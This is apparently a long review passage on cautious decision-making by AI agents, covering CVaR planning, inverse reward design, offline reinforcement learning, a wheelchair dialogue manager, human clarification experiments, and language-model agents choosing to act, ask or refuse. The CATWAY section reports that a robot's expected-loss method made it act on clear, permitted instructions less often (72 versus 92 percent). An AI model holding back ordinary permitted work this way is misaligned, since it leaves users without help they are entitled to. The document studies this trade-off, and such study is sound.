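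Eriksson and Dimitrakakis applied the exponential to each model's expected result and found little benefit. In a gridworld, over about 100 runs, the risk-averse agent behaved almost exactly like the risk-neutral one, apart from a minor difference in the number of falls. The agent's uncertainty shrank as it saw more of the grid, so its aversion to that uncertainty had less and less effect. In a second task, pricing financial options, an agent with a very mild aversion was overly cautious, while agents with ten and a hundred times as much aversion behaved much like a risk-neutral one. More aversion should produce more caution, so this result probably comes from the noisy training method rather than the aversion.

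### Bad models and bad luck together

A bad result can come from a bad model, bad luck, or both. Sharma and colleagues average out the luck within each model before they apply CVaR. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the total reward of a run, which accounts for both model risk and luck. They prove that this is equivalent to planning against an adversary that can distort the probabilities of both, subject to one overall limit. With α = 0.2, the adversary can make any course of events at most five times as likely. For example, it might make a bad model 2.5 times as likely and a run of bad luck within that model twice as likely. An agent that plans this way may turn down a favourable bet even when it knows the odds exactly, whereas an agent averse only to model risk would accept it.

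Rigter and colleagues ran each planner 2,000 times on each of two tasks. The first is a betting game in which the agent starts with 10, plays six rounds, and can bet up to 10 in each. The agent doesn't know the probability of winning. Under its belief, that probability averages 10 in 11, but there is some chance that the odds are bad. In the second task, a car chooses between highways, main roads, streets and lanes without knowing how long each kind usually takes. It receives 80 for arriving, minus the travel time. The table gives the average total reward over the worst 3 percent of runs, the worst 20 percent, and all runs.

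| Task | Planner | Worst 3% | Worst 20% | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | Risk-neutral | 0 | 17.1 | 59.4 |
| Betting | CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0 | 20.1 | 46.8 |
| Betting | CVaR, α = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Driving | Risk-neutral | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| Driving | CVaR, α = 0.2 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Driving | CVaR, α = 0.03 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

In the driving task, setting α to 0.2 improved the worst fifth of runs by 6.3 and lowered the overall average by 24 percent. In the betting game, it improved the worst fifth by 3.0, only about twice the standard error, and lowered the average by 21 percent. With α = 0.03, the agent almost stopped betting and kept the 10 it started with.

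Milder caution can lower average performance much less. In the driving task with α = 0.2, one rival method was a policy-gradient learner, which improves its policy in small steps and can get stuck before it reaches the best one. It scored 24.7 in the worst fifth of runs, which Rigter and colleagues count as a poor result, but its overall average was 49.7. Compared with the risk-neutral planner, it scored 3.2 higher in the worst fifth and only 0.5 lower on average. The best planner scored another 3.1 higher in the worst fifth, but its average was a further 11.3 lower.

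Another method in the comparison applied CVaR to the mean model, so it accounted for the risk from chance but not for uncertainty about the model. In the driving task with α = 0.2, it averaged 20.4 in the worst fifth of runs, no better than the risk-neutral planner, and its overall average was 13.5 lower. In the betting game with α = 0.03, it still ended with nothing in the worst 3 percent of runs. Rigter and colleagues explain that the mean model understates the chance of losing repeatedly. This is the same error as on the two crossings, and applying CVaR to the mean model does not correct it. For example, the chance of losing the first two bets is 0.8 percent under the mean model but 5 percent under the full belief.

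The planner that did best in the driving task took about three times as long as the risk-neutral one, and its running time grows quickly with problem size. In the betting game, a more exact method did slightly better but needed nearly two and a half hours of computing.

Rigter and colleagues drew the true model for every run from the agent's own belief, so the averages show how much caution lowers the average score when the belief is right. Because of the reweighting theorem, the scores for the worst fifth also give guarantees for some wrong beliefs. In the driving task, the cautious planner would average at least 27.8 if the true probability of every model were at most five times what the agent assumed, while the risk-neutral planner is guaranteed only 21.5.

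### When the reward is the doubtful part

Most of the agents described so far knew their rewards. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a designer who writes a reward function for the situations they have in mind and overlooks others. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The more true reward a robot following the written function would earn on the designer's training map, the more likely the designer was to write that function:

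P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true reward earned on the training map)

A larger β means more trust in the designer. In the example, the training map has grass, dirt and targets, but no lava. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot remains uncertain about the reward for lava. It draws a set of reward functions from its belief and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across them.

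Lava covered 5 percent of the squares on the test maps, and the experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot touched it. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided it when it had a sensor for each kind of ground. It did almost as well in a harder version, where it received 50 raw measurements and nobody had defined a category for lava. Both robots did much worse when the designer wrote the reward for the output of a classifier that had categories only for dirt, grass and targets. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot faced a harder inference problem because it had to work out its uncertainty about the reward from behaviour planned using the classifier's labels.

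This experiment changed two things at once, giving the cautious robot a belief over reward functions and making it plan for the worst of them. The paper notes that a robot with the same belief and no aversion would follow the mean reward, but the main experiment did not include such a robot. If the belief about lava is centred on zero, that robot would treat lava as neutral ground and drive across it whenever that was shorter. So the aversion probably caused the difference in behaviour, although the results don't show this directly.

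Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first compared several ways of planning for the worst case. Choosing the worst reward function separately at each step worked better than choosing one for the whole route, even though it is more pessimistic. They suggest this is because the number of samples was limited. Choosing one function for the whole route requires a sample that gives low reward to every dangerous kind of ground at once, whereas choosing one at each step lets different samples cover different dangers.

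The worst-case rule's choice also depends on the baseline the robot compares its reward with, just as it can change when an agent counts losses instead of values. The best baseline in these tests was the typical behaviour on the training map, probably because the test maps were similar to it.

The robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold and expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

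Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, made the degree of caution adjustable. Their agent maximises

λ · average + (1 − λ) · CVaR

where both terms are taken over sampled reward functions. With λ = 1 the agent follows the mean reward, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. In one test, a machine ages through four stages, and the agent can replace its parts or leave them alone. Leaving them alone has a low expected penalty, but with a small chance of a very large one, which grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and applied CVaR to the worst 1 percent.

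The agent never replaced any parts when λ = 1. When λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Values of λ between 0 and 1 greatly improved the worst cases while slightly lowering the average. The value of a policy is linear in the rewards, so a standard linear program can find the best policy. Solving a task with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

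In the other test, the agent saw one demonstration, which crossed white squares and avoided red ones, and then had to act in a part of the grid that the demonstration did not cover. An agent with λ = 0 that applied CVaR to its total reward took a short cut through one red square, because white squares probably had a penalty too and the long way round crossed many of them. An agent that applied CVaR to its margin over the demonstrator avoided red entirely. The demonstrator had visited only white squares, so a short cut through red would compare worst with the demonstration under reward functions that penalized red heavily.

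Both versions did better than two earlier methods on the average and on CVaR. However, Brown and colleagues calculated the scores from the agent's own belief, without a true reward function. A policy that maximizes a given blend of average and CVaR must score at least as well on that blend as any other policy, so the result is more a check on the method than a test of caution.

### Caution that raised the true score

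A better test measures how well the agent performs the true task. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) extended the method to continuous movements and compared it with an agent that inferred the same kind of belief from the same demonstrations but maximized its mean reward under that belief.

In one task, a robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. It learned from only three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. The cautious agent collected 8.4 pieces per run and spent 0.1 steps in the border, compared with 1.6 pieces and 1.2 steps for the mean-reward agent.

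Caution made the agent collect five times as much rubbish. In the demonstrations, being in the white area was correlated with doing well, so the mean reward function rewarded staying there about as much as picking up rubbish. An agent could therefore get a high mean reward without collecting much. But many of the sampled reward functions penalized being in the white area, and under those the agent could do well only by collecting rubbish. Caution cannot raise the average reward under the agent's own belief, but here that belief was misleading, and the cautious agent did better on the true task.

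The agent was moderately cautious. Setting λ = 0.8, with CVaR over the worst 5 percent of reward functions, multiplies the weight of those functions by 4.8 and the weight of the others by 0.8.

In a second task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and the demonstrations contained no information about one region of the table. The mean-reward agent spent 13.5 steps per run in that region, and the cautious agent spent 1.7. They spent about the same time at the target, 94.5 steps for the mean-reward agent and 102 for the cautious agent. In the video game Boxing, the cautious agent scored 23.9, while none of the five other methods scored above 1.7.

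These are the strongest results for aversion to model risk in this group of studies, because they score agents on the true task and compare them with a risk-neutral agent. But for the rubbish and boxing tasks, Javed and colleagues report the setting of λ that worked best, and a designer who did not know the true reward could not choose λ this way. The arm and boxing results also come from only three training runs each and varied widely.

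A partly averse agent avoided bad results better than a fully averse one in a navigation task with a known belief. Crossing rough ground was slightly favourable on average but had a 5 percent chance of a penalty of 500. The fully averse agent (λ = 0) did worse than one with λ = 0.2 on both the average and CVaR. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, since an agent that learns only from its worst cases ignores most of its information at each step.

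### Learning from a fixed record

How cautious to be matters most in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent has to learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything out. The main difficulty, according to Rigter, is that if the agent learns a model from the record and looks for the best policy in that model, it tends to find actions that the record doesn't cover and whose value the model overestimates.

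The usual remedy is to make the agent pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Rigter developed two ways to do this. One trains the learned model adversarially, so that it predicts bad outcomes for actions outside the recorded data. The other gives the agent a risk-averse objective, which steers it away from actions whose results are uncertain.

More recent work disputes that pessimism is necessary. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) observes that even Bayesian methods, which already keep a belief over several models, usually add pessimism through CVaR or a similar device, and argues that this limits their ability to adapt. It also cites evidence that offline agents generalise better when they cover more states and actions, which suggests that pessimism may do harm by keeping them close to the recorded data. Its method optimises the policy under a belief over models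 without adding pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also disputes the need for pessimism.

Suppose a task has ten steps. The agent's data show that action A earns 1 per step but include no trials of action B, which earns 5 per step under a quarter of the plausible models and −1 under the rest. B averages only 0.5 per step, so an agent that averaged over the models and had to commit to one action would choose A. An agent that can adapt tries B once and keeps it only if it works. It earns 50 in the good case and 8 in the bad one, or 18.5 on average, while A alone earns 10. An agent that applies CVaR to these totals tries B only if α is above about 0.79. A more cautious agent stays with A and earns 8.5 less on average, but avoids the risk of ending up 2 worse off.

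This favours averaging over the models, but it depends on the models being right about an action that nobody has tried. If B can also break the machine and none of the learned models predicts this, the averaging agent will learn this only by breaking it. CVaR over the same models doesn't protect against an outcome that none of them includes, though methods that penalise an action simply because it is missing from the record offer some protection.

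The dispute is therefore partly about how far to trust a set of learned models beyond the data. To measure the effect of caution alone, an experiment would need to give both agents the same belief over models but different objectives, then score them on the true task. Otherwise, a difference in performance might come from the quality of the learned models. Javed and colleagues ran such an experiment for uncertain rewards.

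### The direction of the error

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true model and chooses how the agent's belief differs from it. The researcher can therefore measure the effect of an error exactly, but the choice of error largely determines whether caution looks worthwhile.

In the two-pull problem, the result depends heavily on this choice. The cautious agent earns 0.45 more than the risk-neutral one if model 2 is certainly true, but 0.55 less if model 1 is certainly true. Sharma and colleagues moved the true probabilities only in the harmful direction, and the test maps of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contained lava but no pots of gold. In the robot-arm task, Javed and colleagues counted every step in the unknown region as a failure, although the demonstrations gave no reason to think the region was bad.

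These are reasonable choices for testing protection against harm, but they leave out the opportunities that a cautious agent misses. Because a plan's average reward is linear in the probabilities of the models, designers' errors cancel out over many tasks if they are as often too pessimistic as too optimistic, and of similar size. The risk-neutral agent then earns more. Caution raises the average only if designers tend to underestimate the probability of the bad models. It can also be worthwhile if a bad result does more harm than the reward function reflects. We can learn whether designers lean towards optimism by comparing the beliefs they wrote down with what happened after people began to use their machines.

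## Studies with people

In the simulations, programs played both the wheelchair's user and the expert. Doshi and Roy also tested their dialogue manager with human speakers and a real speech recogniser, to see whether it works with users. More recently, linguists have described how people choose, using experiments on when they ask a question instead of acting. Neither kind of result can show that minimising expected loss is the right rule, because a system may work for reasons that have little to do with how it ranks its actions, and people may follow a rule that gives them poor results.

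### Four users and 57 dialogues

In the main trial, Doshi and Roy had four users each hold 12 to 15 dialogues with the wheelchair, which took 20 to 25 minutes per person. The manager followed the Bayes-risk rule and could make queries. Its initial model tied one keyword strongly to each state, such as "printer" to the printer, and treated all other keywords as equally likely in every state. It therefore had to learn most of each user's vocabulary during the session. Fifteen sampled models sufficed, although Doshi and Roy do not report trying fewer or more with the chair.

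The manager completed all 57 dialogues and never tried to drive anyone to the wrong place, which is what Doshi and Roy mean by a serious error. It made at least one query in 79 percent of the dialogues in the first half of the sessions and in 48 percent of those in the second half. The need for queries also fell when a user asked for the same place again:

| Request for a given place | Requests | Requests with a query | Share |
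|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29 | 22 | 76% |
| Second | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Third | 8 | 2 | 25% |

Doshi and Roy report that the drop from the second request to the third is significant at the 5 percent level. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, but it treats the requests as independent, and they came from only four people. The last row also includes only places that a user chose to request three times, and users may have returned to places the chair already handled well. Doshi and Roy consider the trial too small for strong conclusions. They add that new users tried many places and phrasings, which would have produced more queries early on even if the manager had learned nothing, and that they could not allow for this effect.

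The absence of wrong trips is encouraging, but 57 dialogues are too few to rule out a moderate error rate. If the dialogues were independent, a true rate of up to about 5 percent would be compatible with seeing no errors. With a penalty of 500 for a wrong trip, as in one of the simulations, a 5 percent rate would mean an average loss of 25 per dialogue. The manager completed only about 21 of the dialogues without the help of a query, and for those alone the true rate could be as high as about 13 percent.

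No user tried a passive agent, a mean-model manager or one that chose its actions at random, so nobody knows how many wrong trips those would have made. The trial shows that the whole system can work with real speech, but it doesn't separate the effects of the ranking of actions, the queries, and ordinary confirming questions, which any reasonable dialogue manager would ask.

### How the users answered

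In one of the dialogues that Doshi and Roy excerpt, a user asked for the forecast, a word that the manager had no information about. The expected loss was high enough to trigger a query, so a window opened on the screen and the user selected the action of showing the weather. When the same user later asked for the forecast again, the manager had learned enough from that one answer to ask whether they wanted the weather, but not enough to show it without asking. The user said yes, and the manager showed the weather.

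In a harder case, a user wanted tea from the kitchen, near the coffee machine, and the recogniser transcribed "coffee" as "copy". The user made the request three times before the manager asked what it should do. The user told it to confirm the coffee machine area, then had to answer several more ordinary questions before the chair accepted the destination. In a later dialogue the recogniser made the same mistake, but the manager had learned to account for it and immediately asked the right confirming question. The first dialogue counts as a success because the chair did not choose a wrong place, but a count of wrong trips doesn't measure how much patience the user needed.

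The method requires the expert to ignore anything the agent has not heard. The user who selected the weather was probably answering from their own knowledge of what they wanted, since the manager had received only an unknown word and another question would have been reasonable. The resulting association was correct because "forecast" does go with the weather, but if the recogniser had output "coffee" instead, the same answer would have taught the manager to connect coffee with the weather. The user who wanted tea recommended a confirming question despite knowing the destination, as the method requires. Two dialogues are too few to tell which kind of answer is more common.

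The trial also does not show whether users can use the manager's statements about how certain it is. In the printed dialogues, the manager only says that it is confused and asks what to do, without the graded wording that Doshi and Roy proposed. They regarded queries as a first step and were still looking for better ways for users to help a confused system.

Doshi and Roy do not say who the four users were. In a thesis written a year earlier, Doshi thanks friends and labmates for their patience as subjects. If the four users were also friends or labmates, they would have known more about robots than most wheelchair users do, and might have found the queries easier to answer.

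### Earlier tests without queries

Doshi and Roy had already tried a simpler manager with people in 2007. It planned with the mean model, could not make queries, and learned from scores that the user entered on a screen. They kept the wheelchair stationary to save time, and they call the tests anecdotal. The tests are still useful evidence of how wrong a designer's guesses about speech can be.

The initial model gave a 60 percent chance of hearing the expected keyword for each of five destinations. When one user asked for the parking lot, only 9 percent of the keywords were the expected ones. The designer had not tied 73 percent of them to any place, and had tied the other 18 percent to a different place. The user mostly called the parking lot "the deck", and the recogniser tended to confuse "deck" with "desk", which suggested the information desk. People also named one place to describe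 another, as in "the elevator by the information desk", which was the hardest habit for the manager to learn.

Over 36 dialogues with this user, the manager that learned earned 37.2 on average, against −16.9 for one that kept its initial model. With learning, the average rose from −188 to 49 at the parking lot but fell from 39 to −36 at the information desk, because of a single very bad dialogue. Another test of 36 dialogues used recorded speech put through the recogniser, excluding recordings that contained no keywords. The gap was smaller in this test, 55.9 against 45.0.

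Doshi and Roy doubted whether expected reward was the right criterion, especially in health care, because dialogues occasionally went badly. However, the Bayes-risk rule they adopted next also maximises an average. Letting the manager ask for help before acting was probably the more important change for safety. They also made this change because, in their laboratory tests, scoring was tedious and it was hard to explain to users which scores would produce the behaviour they wanted, while telling the chair what to do seemed easier.

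*A Bayesian Method for Learning POMDP Observation Parameters for Robot Interaction*, by Atrash and Pineau, is later work on a different wheelchair. They used a hand-built model in place of the user who would advise the finished system, so the paper adds no evidence from people. In their main experiments, the agent consulted this model at every step for tens of thousands of steps, which no user would tolerate.

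### When people ask instead of answering

A dialogue manager that asks for clarification when its expected loss is high might seem natural to users if they do the same. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (*Act or Clarify?*, 2026) tested whether people ask for clarification when they stand to lose a lot by acting without it.

In the first experiment, 125 people read short scenes. In one, a customer walks into a bar and asks what drinks there are. The participant, as the bartender, could list all the drinks, list only one category (for example, soft drinks for a customer who wants something without alcohol), list only the other, or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had either four drinks or eight, and a full answer took more effort with eight. The scene also said either that customers were equally likely to want each category or that they almost certainly wanted a particular one. Each person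 saw all four combinations once, each in a different scene.

With eight drinks, being unsure what the customer wanted made people's odds of asking nearly five times as high (an effect of 1.58 in log-odds, 95 percent credible interval 0.75 to 2.48). With four drinks, uncertainty made no clear difference to asking (−0.21, interval −0.99 to 0.58), and people who were unsure gave the full list more often instead (2.00, interval 0.87 to 3.74). The two intervals for asking do not overlap, which is good evidence that the effect of uncertainty on asking depends on how much effort the full answer takes.

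Tsvilodub and colleagues also predicted that uncertainty would not change how often people listed all eight drinks. They found no clear change, but the interval runs from −0.32 to 2.66, so a large increase remains possible.

The second experiment tested physical actions instead of answers. Another 120 people read requests, such as a friend asking them to get a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. The analysis excluded two people who failed attention checks. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to open each cabinet, ask which one held the pots, ask why they should do it, say "OK" and do nothing, or simply do nothing. The possible mistakes ranged from trivial ones, like opening the wrong cabinet, to serious ones, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The table gives the average change in the ratings, with 95 percent intervals.

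| Change in the scene | Asking for clarification | Acting directly |
|---|---|---|
| From no uncertainty to low | +19.9 (14.8 to 24.9) | −25.9 (−30.4 to −21.3) |
| From low uncertainty to high | 0.0 (−5.0 to 5.2) | −7.9 (−11.4 to −4.4) |
| From cheap mistakes to costly ones | +4.5 (0.4 to 8.5) | −6.6 (−9.7 to −3.5) |

People were more inclined to ask clarifying questions when there was any doubt, and slightly more inclined when mistakes had worse consequences. Doubt raised the rating for clarifying questions by 22.7 points more than the rating for asking why (interval 15.8 to 29.5), so it did not just make people more talkative.

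Asking did not rise further when uncertainty went from low to high. If all cabinets are equally likely, adding a third cabinet raises the chance of a wrong guess from 1/2 to 2/3, so the expected loss grows one-third as much as it did when the second cabinet was added. If asking rose in proportion to expected loss, the rating would have risen by about another 6.6 points, which is just outside the interval. A threshold would explain the result, because more uncertainty makes no difference once the expected loss exceeds it. A Bayes-risk agent behaves this way, but so does someone who asks whenever there is any doubt, without considering how bad a mistake would be.

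The ratings for minor and serious mistakes give some support to that simpler habit. If people weighed the chance of a mistake by how serious it would be, a little doubt should have raised the rating for asking much more at the door than at the cabinet. It raised the rating by 21.2 points when mistakes were serious and by 18.6 when they were minor, and the intervals overlap almost entirely. Tsvilodub and colleagues see the same trade-off in both experiments, but the interaction their theory predicts is clear only in the first.

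The steady decline in direct action is also hard to interpret, because the analysis pooled the ratings of the separate actions. A person determined to open one of the cabinets would rate each action lower when there were three cabinets than when there was only one, so part of the decline may come from dividing the same willingness to act among more options.

### Expected regret as a model of asking

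Tsvilodub and colleagues based their model of the first experiment on *expected regret*, the same quantity as the smallest expected loss that the Bayes-risk agent compares with its query cost. The kind of uncertainty is different, though, because the hidden state is what the customer wants, and the chair would learn it by asking an ordinary question instead of querying the expert.

In the model, a partial list is worth 1 if it covers what the customer wants and 0 if it doesn't. A full list is always worth 1 − δ, where δ is the effort of giving it. If ε is the probability that the customer wants the less likely category, the better partial list has an expected regret of ε and the full list has one of δ. The bartender's best action is whichever has the smaller regret, so

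expected regret = min(ε, δ)

This explains why uncertainty mattered only with the long list. However unsure the bartender is, the regret cannot exceed the effort of listing everything, and with four drinks that effort is small. The chance of asking then rises smoothly with the expected regret x:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(x − c)))

Here c is the regret at which people ask half the time, and τ determines how sharply the chance rises around it. If the person does not ask, they choose among the answers, favouring those with a higher expected value. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated all these numbers from the participants' choices and obtained average values of 3.60 for τ and 0.18 for c. With the averages for ε and δ, the model works out as follows:

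| Condition | ε | δ | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight drinks, preference unclear | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight drinks, preference fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four drinks, preference unclear | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four drinks, preference fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

An agent with a fixed query cost of 0.18 would always ask in the first condition and never in the other three. The fitted curve is much flatter. Each person may decide partly at random, or everyone may have a firm threshold but the thresholds differ. With one choice per person in each condition, the experiment can hardly distinguish these explanations.

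The model reproduced how often people asked, and it predicted the data better than a version without the effort of answering (δ = 0) or one without uncertainty (ε = 0). Its advantage over the better of these was far too large to be due to chance. This comparison is less demanding than it looks, because setting either number to zero makes the smaller of the two zero in every condition. Under the model's equations, both reduced versions therefore predict a constant rate of asking. The comparison rules out a constant rate, but not a simple rule in which uncertainty and effort each add to the urge to ask. A more serious alternative, which used the average regret of all possible answers instead of the regret of the best one, also predicted the data less well than the full model.

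The model did not capture the full pattern of answers. When the customer's preference was unclear, it predicted that people would choose the two partial lists equally often, but they favoured the category mentioned last in the scene. A check on all four responses together indicated a poor fit (probability about 0.003), but the same check on asking alone did not (0.48). The model may also miss the conditions in which people listed everything more often than they asked.

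Tsvilodub and colleagues did not fit the model to the second experiment because they would have to measure the tedium of a long answer and the damage from breaking down the wrong door on the same scale, and they see no obvious way to do so.

Even a perfect fit would not show that people ask as often as they should. Participants responded to imagined scenes, so no customer or friend reacted in a way that would reveal whether asking had been worthwhile. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that c could represent the drawbacks of asking, which might include looking incompetent in front of a superior, but they did not vary those drawbacks. They estimated c from the same choices that the model explains, so someone who asks far too many questions would get a low c.

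## Tests on language-model agents

Many newer agents, from shopping assistants to robots, use a language model to plan in words and to call other software. When a request is unclear, such an agent has to decide whether to act on its best guess or ask first, and several groups have based this decision on expected loss. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, state the rule in general form. If R(b) is the smallest expected loss available under the present belief b, and b′ is the belief after an answer, asking is better than acting now exactly when

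R(b) − E[R(b′)] > c

where c is the price of the question. The 2008 rule is the case in which the answer removes the whole loss, so that E[R(b′)] is zero.

These systems use the same decision rule as the 2008 Bayes-risk agent, but they usually do not solve a set of sampled world models as it did. They are uncertain about a hidden fact, such as what the user wants, in a task whose rewards or losses are specified in advance. Tests of these systems therefore provide some evidence about when an agent should ask a question, but very little about whether it should rank its actions by averaging over solved POMDPs.

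### A question or a shot

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a cooperative version of the game Battleship. A captain looks for ships hidden on a 64-square grid. On each turn, the captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question to a teammate who can see the board. The captain has at most 15 questions and 40 shots per game.

The captain is uncertain about the board. A program samples boards that fit everything seen so far and gives each a weight, so the probabilities come from these samples rather than from the language model's stated confidence in itself. The language model proposes questions and translates them into short programs, which compute the answer for each sampled board. Because the teammate sometimes errs, boards that match a reply keep 0.9 of their weight and the others keep 0.1. Doshi-Velez and colleagues reweighted their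 models in the same way, with 0.7 and 0.3.

The captain chooses between asking a question and shooting by looking one step ahead. It asks a question if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, exceeds the best chance now. Suppose the best square now has a 50 percent chance of a hit. After a yes, the best square would have an 80 percent chance, and after a no, 40 percent. If both answers are equally likely, the average is 60 percent, or 57 percent after the discount, so the captain asks. This calculation works only if the captain picks a new best square after each answer. The printed formula averages each square's chance over the answers first, which gives the present chance, so a captain that followed it literally would never ask. The captains in the experiment did ask questions, so the program presumably picks the best square after each answer.

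The main score, F1, combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. Over 54 games per strategy, the small model Llama-4-Scout scored 0.367 by itself and 0.764 with the full Bayesian method. GPT-4o rose from 0.450 to 0.782. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, scored 0.716 without the method. Both assisted models beat GPT-5 in about two-thirds of matched games, and Llama-4-Scout did so at about 1 percent of GPT-5's cost.

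The ask-or-shoot rule accounts for only part of the improvement, because the full method also selects the questions and the shots. Better questions alone added 0.02 to 0.03 to the score. The weaker models had tended to use up their questions at the start, but with the rule's lookahead they spread them over the game, as people do. The setting also suited a Bayesian method unusually well, because someone could write a program that generates legal boards. Grand and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in a less structured setting might have to learn such a generator.

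### What the user wants

No such generator exists for users' wishes, so the next two systems take their probabilities from the language model. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model states a probability for each possibility. For every question it might ask, the agent simulates the answers, has the model restate its probabilities after each one, and computes the expected gain in the quality of its final choice. It asks the question with the largest expected gain if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking.

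One test pairs an animal guessing game, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, with a medical diagnosis task, with a reward of 10. In a published example with a penalty of 0.05 per question, no single confidence threshold would have produced both of the agent's decisions. It stopped and guessed the animal correctly at a stated confidence of 55 percent, but kept asking questions about the patient after its confidence passed 90 percent, when its diagnosis was still wrong.

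With GPT-4.1 and the same penalty per question, the agent scored 9.07 on a total that counts ten animal games for each diagnosis, compared with 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions and 7.84 for the best confidence threshold. With a penalty of 0.01, asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher than the agent, 14.40 against 14.14.

The results with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, are more troubling. The agent beat the best baseline by 1.36 when the penalty per question was 0.05, but trailed it by 0.90 at a penalty of 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20. These margins are uncertain, since a second table in the paper implies a lead of only 0.26 at 0.05. At the highest penalty, the agent scored −0.96, while one that never asked would have scored zero. If the agent's probabilities had been sound, asking only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty would have done at least as well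 on average as acting at once. Unless this shortfall is noise, the agent overestimated how much its questions would help.

One possible cause is that nothing makes the restated probabilities consistent with the original ones. Suppose the model gives its top answer 60 percent, and would give it 90 percent after a yes and 70 percent after a no, with both replies equally likely. The average is 80 percent, but Bayes' rule requires it to be 60, so the question appears to raise accuracy by 20 points even if it is useless.

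The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in form to the 2008 agent. It keeps a finite, weighted list of things the user might mean. A language model proposes the entries, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and scores each candidate action against each entry. But the entries are sentences about the user's wishes, not models to be solved. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider exact POMDP planning intractable here, so the assistant looks only one step ahead.

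In a household planning task with a simulated user, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. When the user can easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often answers instead of asking, because it takes into account that acting can also be informative. When reasoning models decided for themselves whether to ask for clarification, they asked less often the more effort they put into reasoning.

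### Execute, ask or refuse

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, adds a third option for robots, which is to refuse. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the operator writes down the loss from each response:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses the response with the smallest expected loss. If the four probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, executing has an expected loss of 0.74 and asking 0.97, so the robot executes. Moving two percentage points from "clear" to "unsafe" raises the expected loss to 1.14 for executing and 0.99 for asking, so the robot asks.

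The probabilities come from eleven calls to a language model. The model classifies the instruction in ten of them and rates its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1 in the last. A logistic regression fitted to 432 labelled household instructions turns these classifications and ratings into probabilities. Derner then tested the regression, without refitting it, with three small models, each with and without a reasoning step.

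| Method | Household | New robot settings | Outside benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-loss rule with fitted probabilities | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Act on the likeliest kind if above a threshold | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Prompt that states the loss table | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Prompt that asks for a decision | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

The figures are average losses per instruction. The rule beat both prompts on household instructions with all six model set-ups, but it also used labelled examples and ten extra calls, which the prompts did not. The threshold method is a fairer comparison because it used the same examples and ten calls, and its losses did not differ significantly from the rule's outside the household setting. Minimising expected loss was therefore clearly better than asking the model what to do, but it had no demonstrated advantage over a well-fitted confidence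 threshold in unfamiliar settings.

With the method, the robot executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any of the six set-ups. This is reassuring but does not distinguish the method from the plain prompt, with which the robot executed only one across all six. The method's caution also made the robot less likely to act on clear instructions at once. On household tasks it did so 72 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent with the plain prompt. All decisions were made in text, without moving a physical robot.

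### Acting on a stored fact

An agent that works for the same person for months relies on stored facts, some of which are out of date. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address saved sixty days ago. The agent might reasonably use the address unchecked for routine documents but confirm it before sending something valuable.

Checking can stop being worthwhile when the stakes are high enough. Suppose the address is wrong with probability 0.2, declining to ship has a loss of 1, and a check adds a loss of 0.1 and is right 90 percent of the time. By expected loss alone, the agent should ship unchecked if a wrong delivery would lose less than 2, and check if it would lose between 2 and 32. Above 32, it should decline without checking, because the address would still have a 2.7 percent chance of being wrong after a check found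 no error. The 2008 agent assumes that its expert is always right, so it has no such upper limit.

The system estimates the probability that each stored fact is wrong from features such as its age, its source, conflicting evidence and the language model's stated confidence. It allows an action only if two conditions hold:

- the expected loss is at most 0.5, and no greater than the loss from declining;
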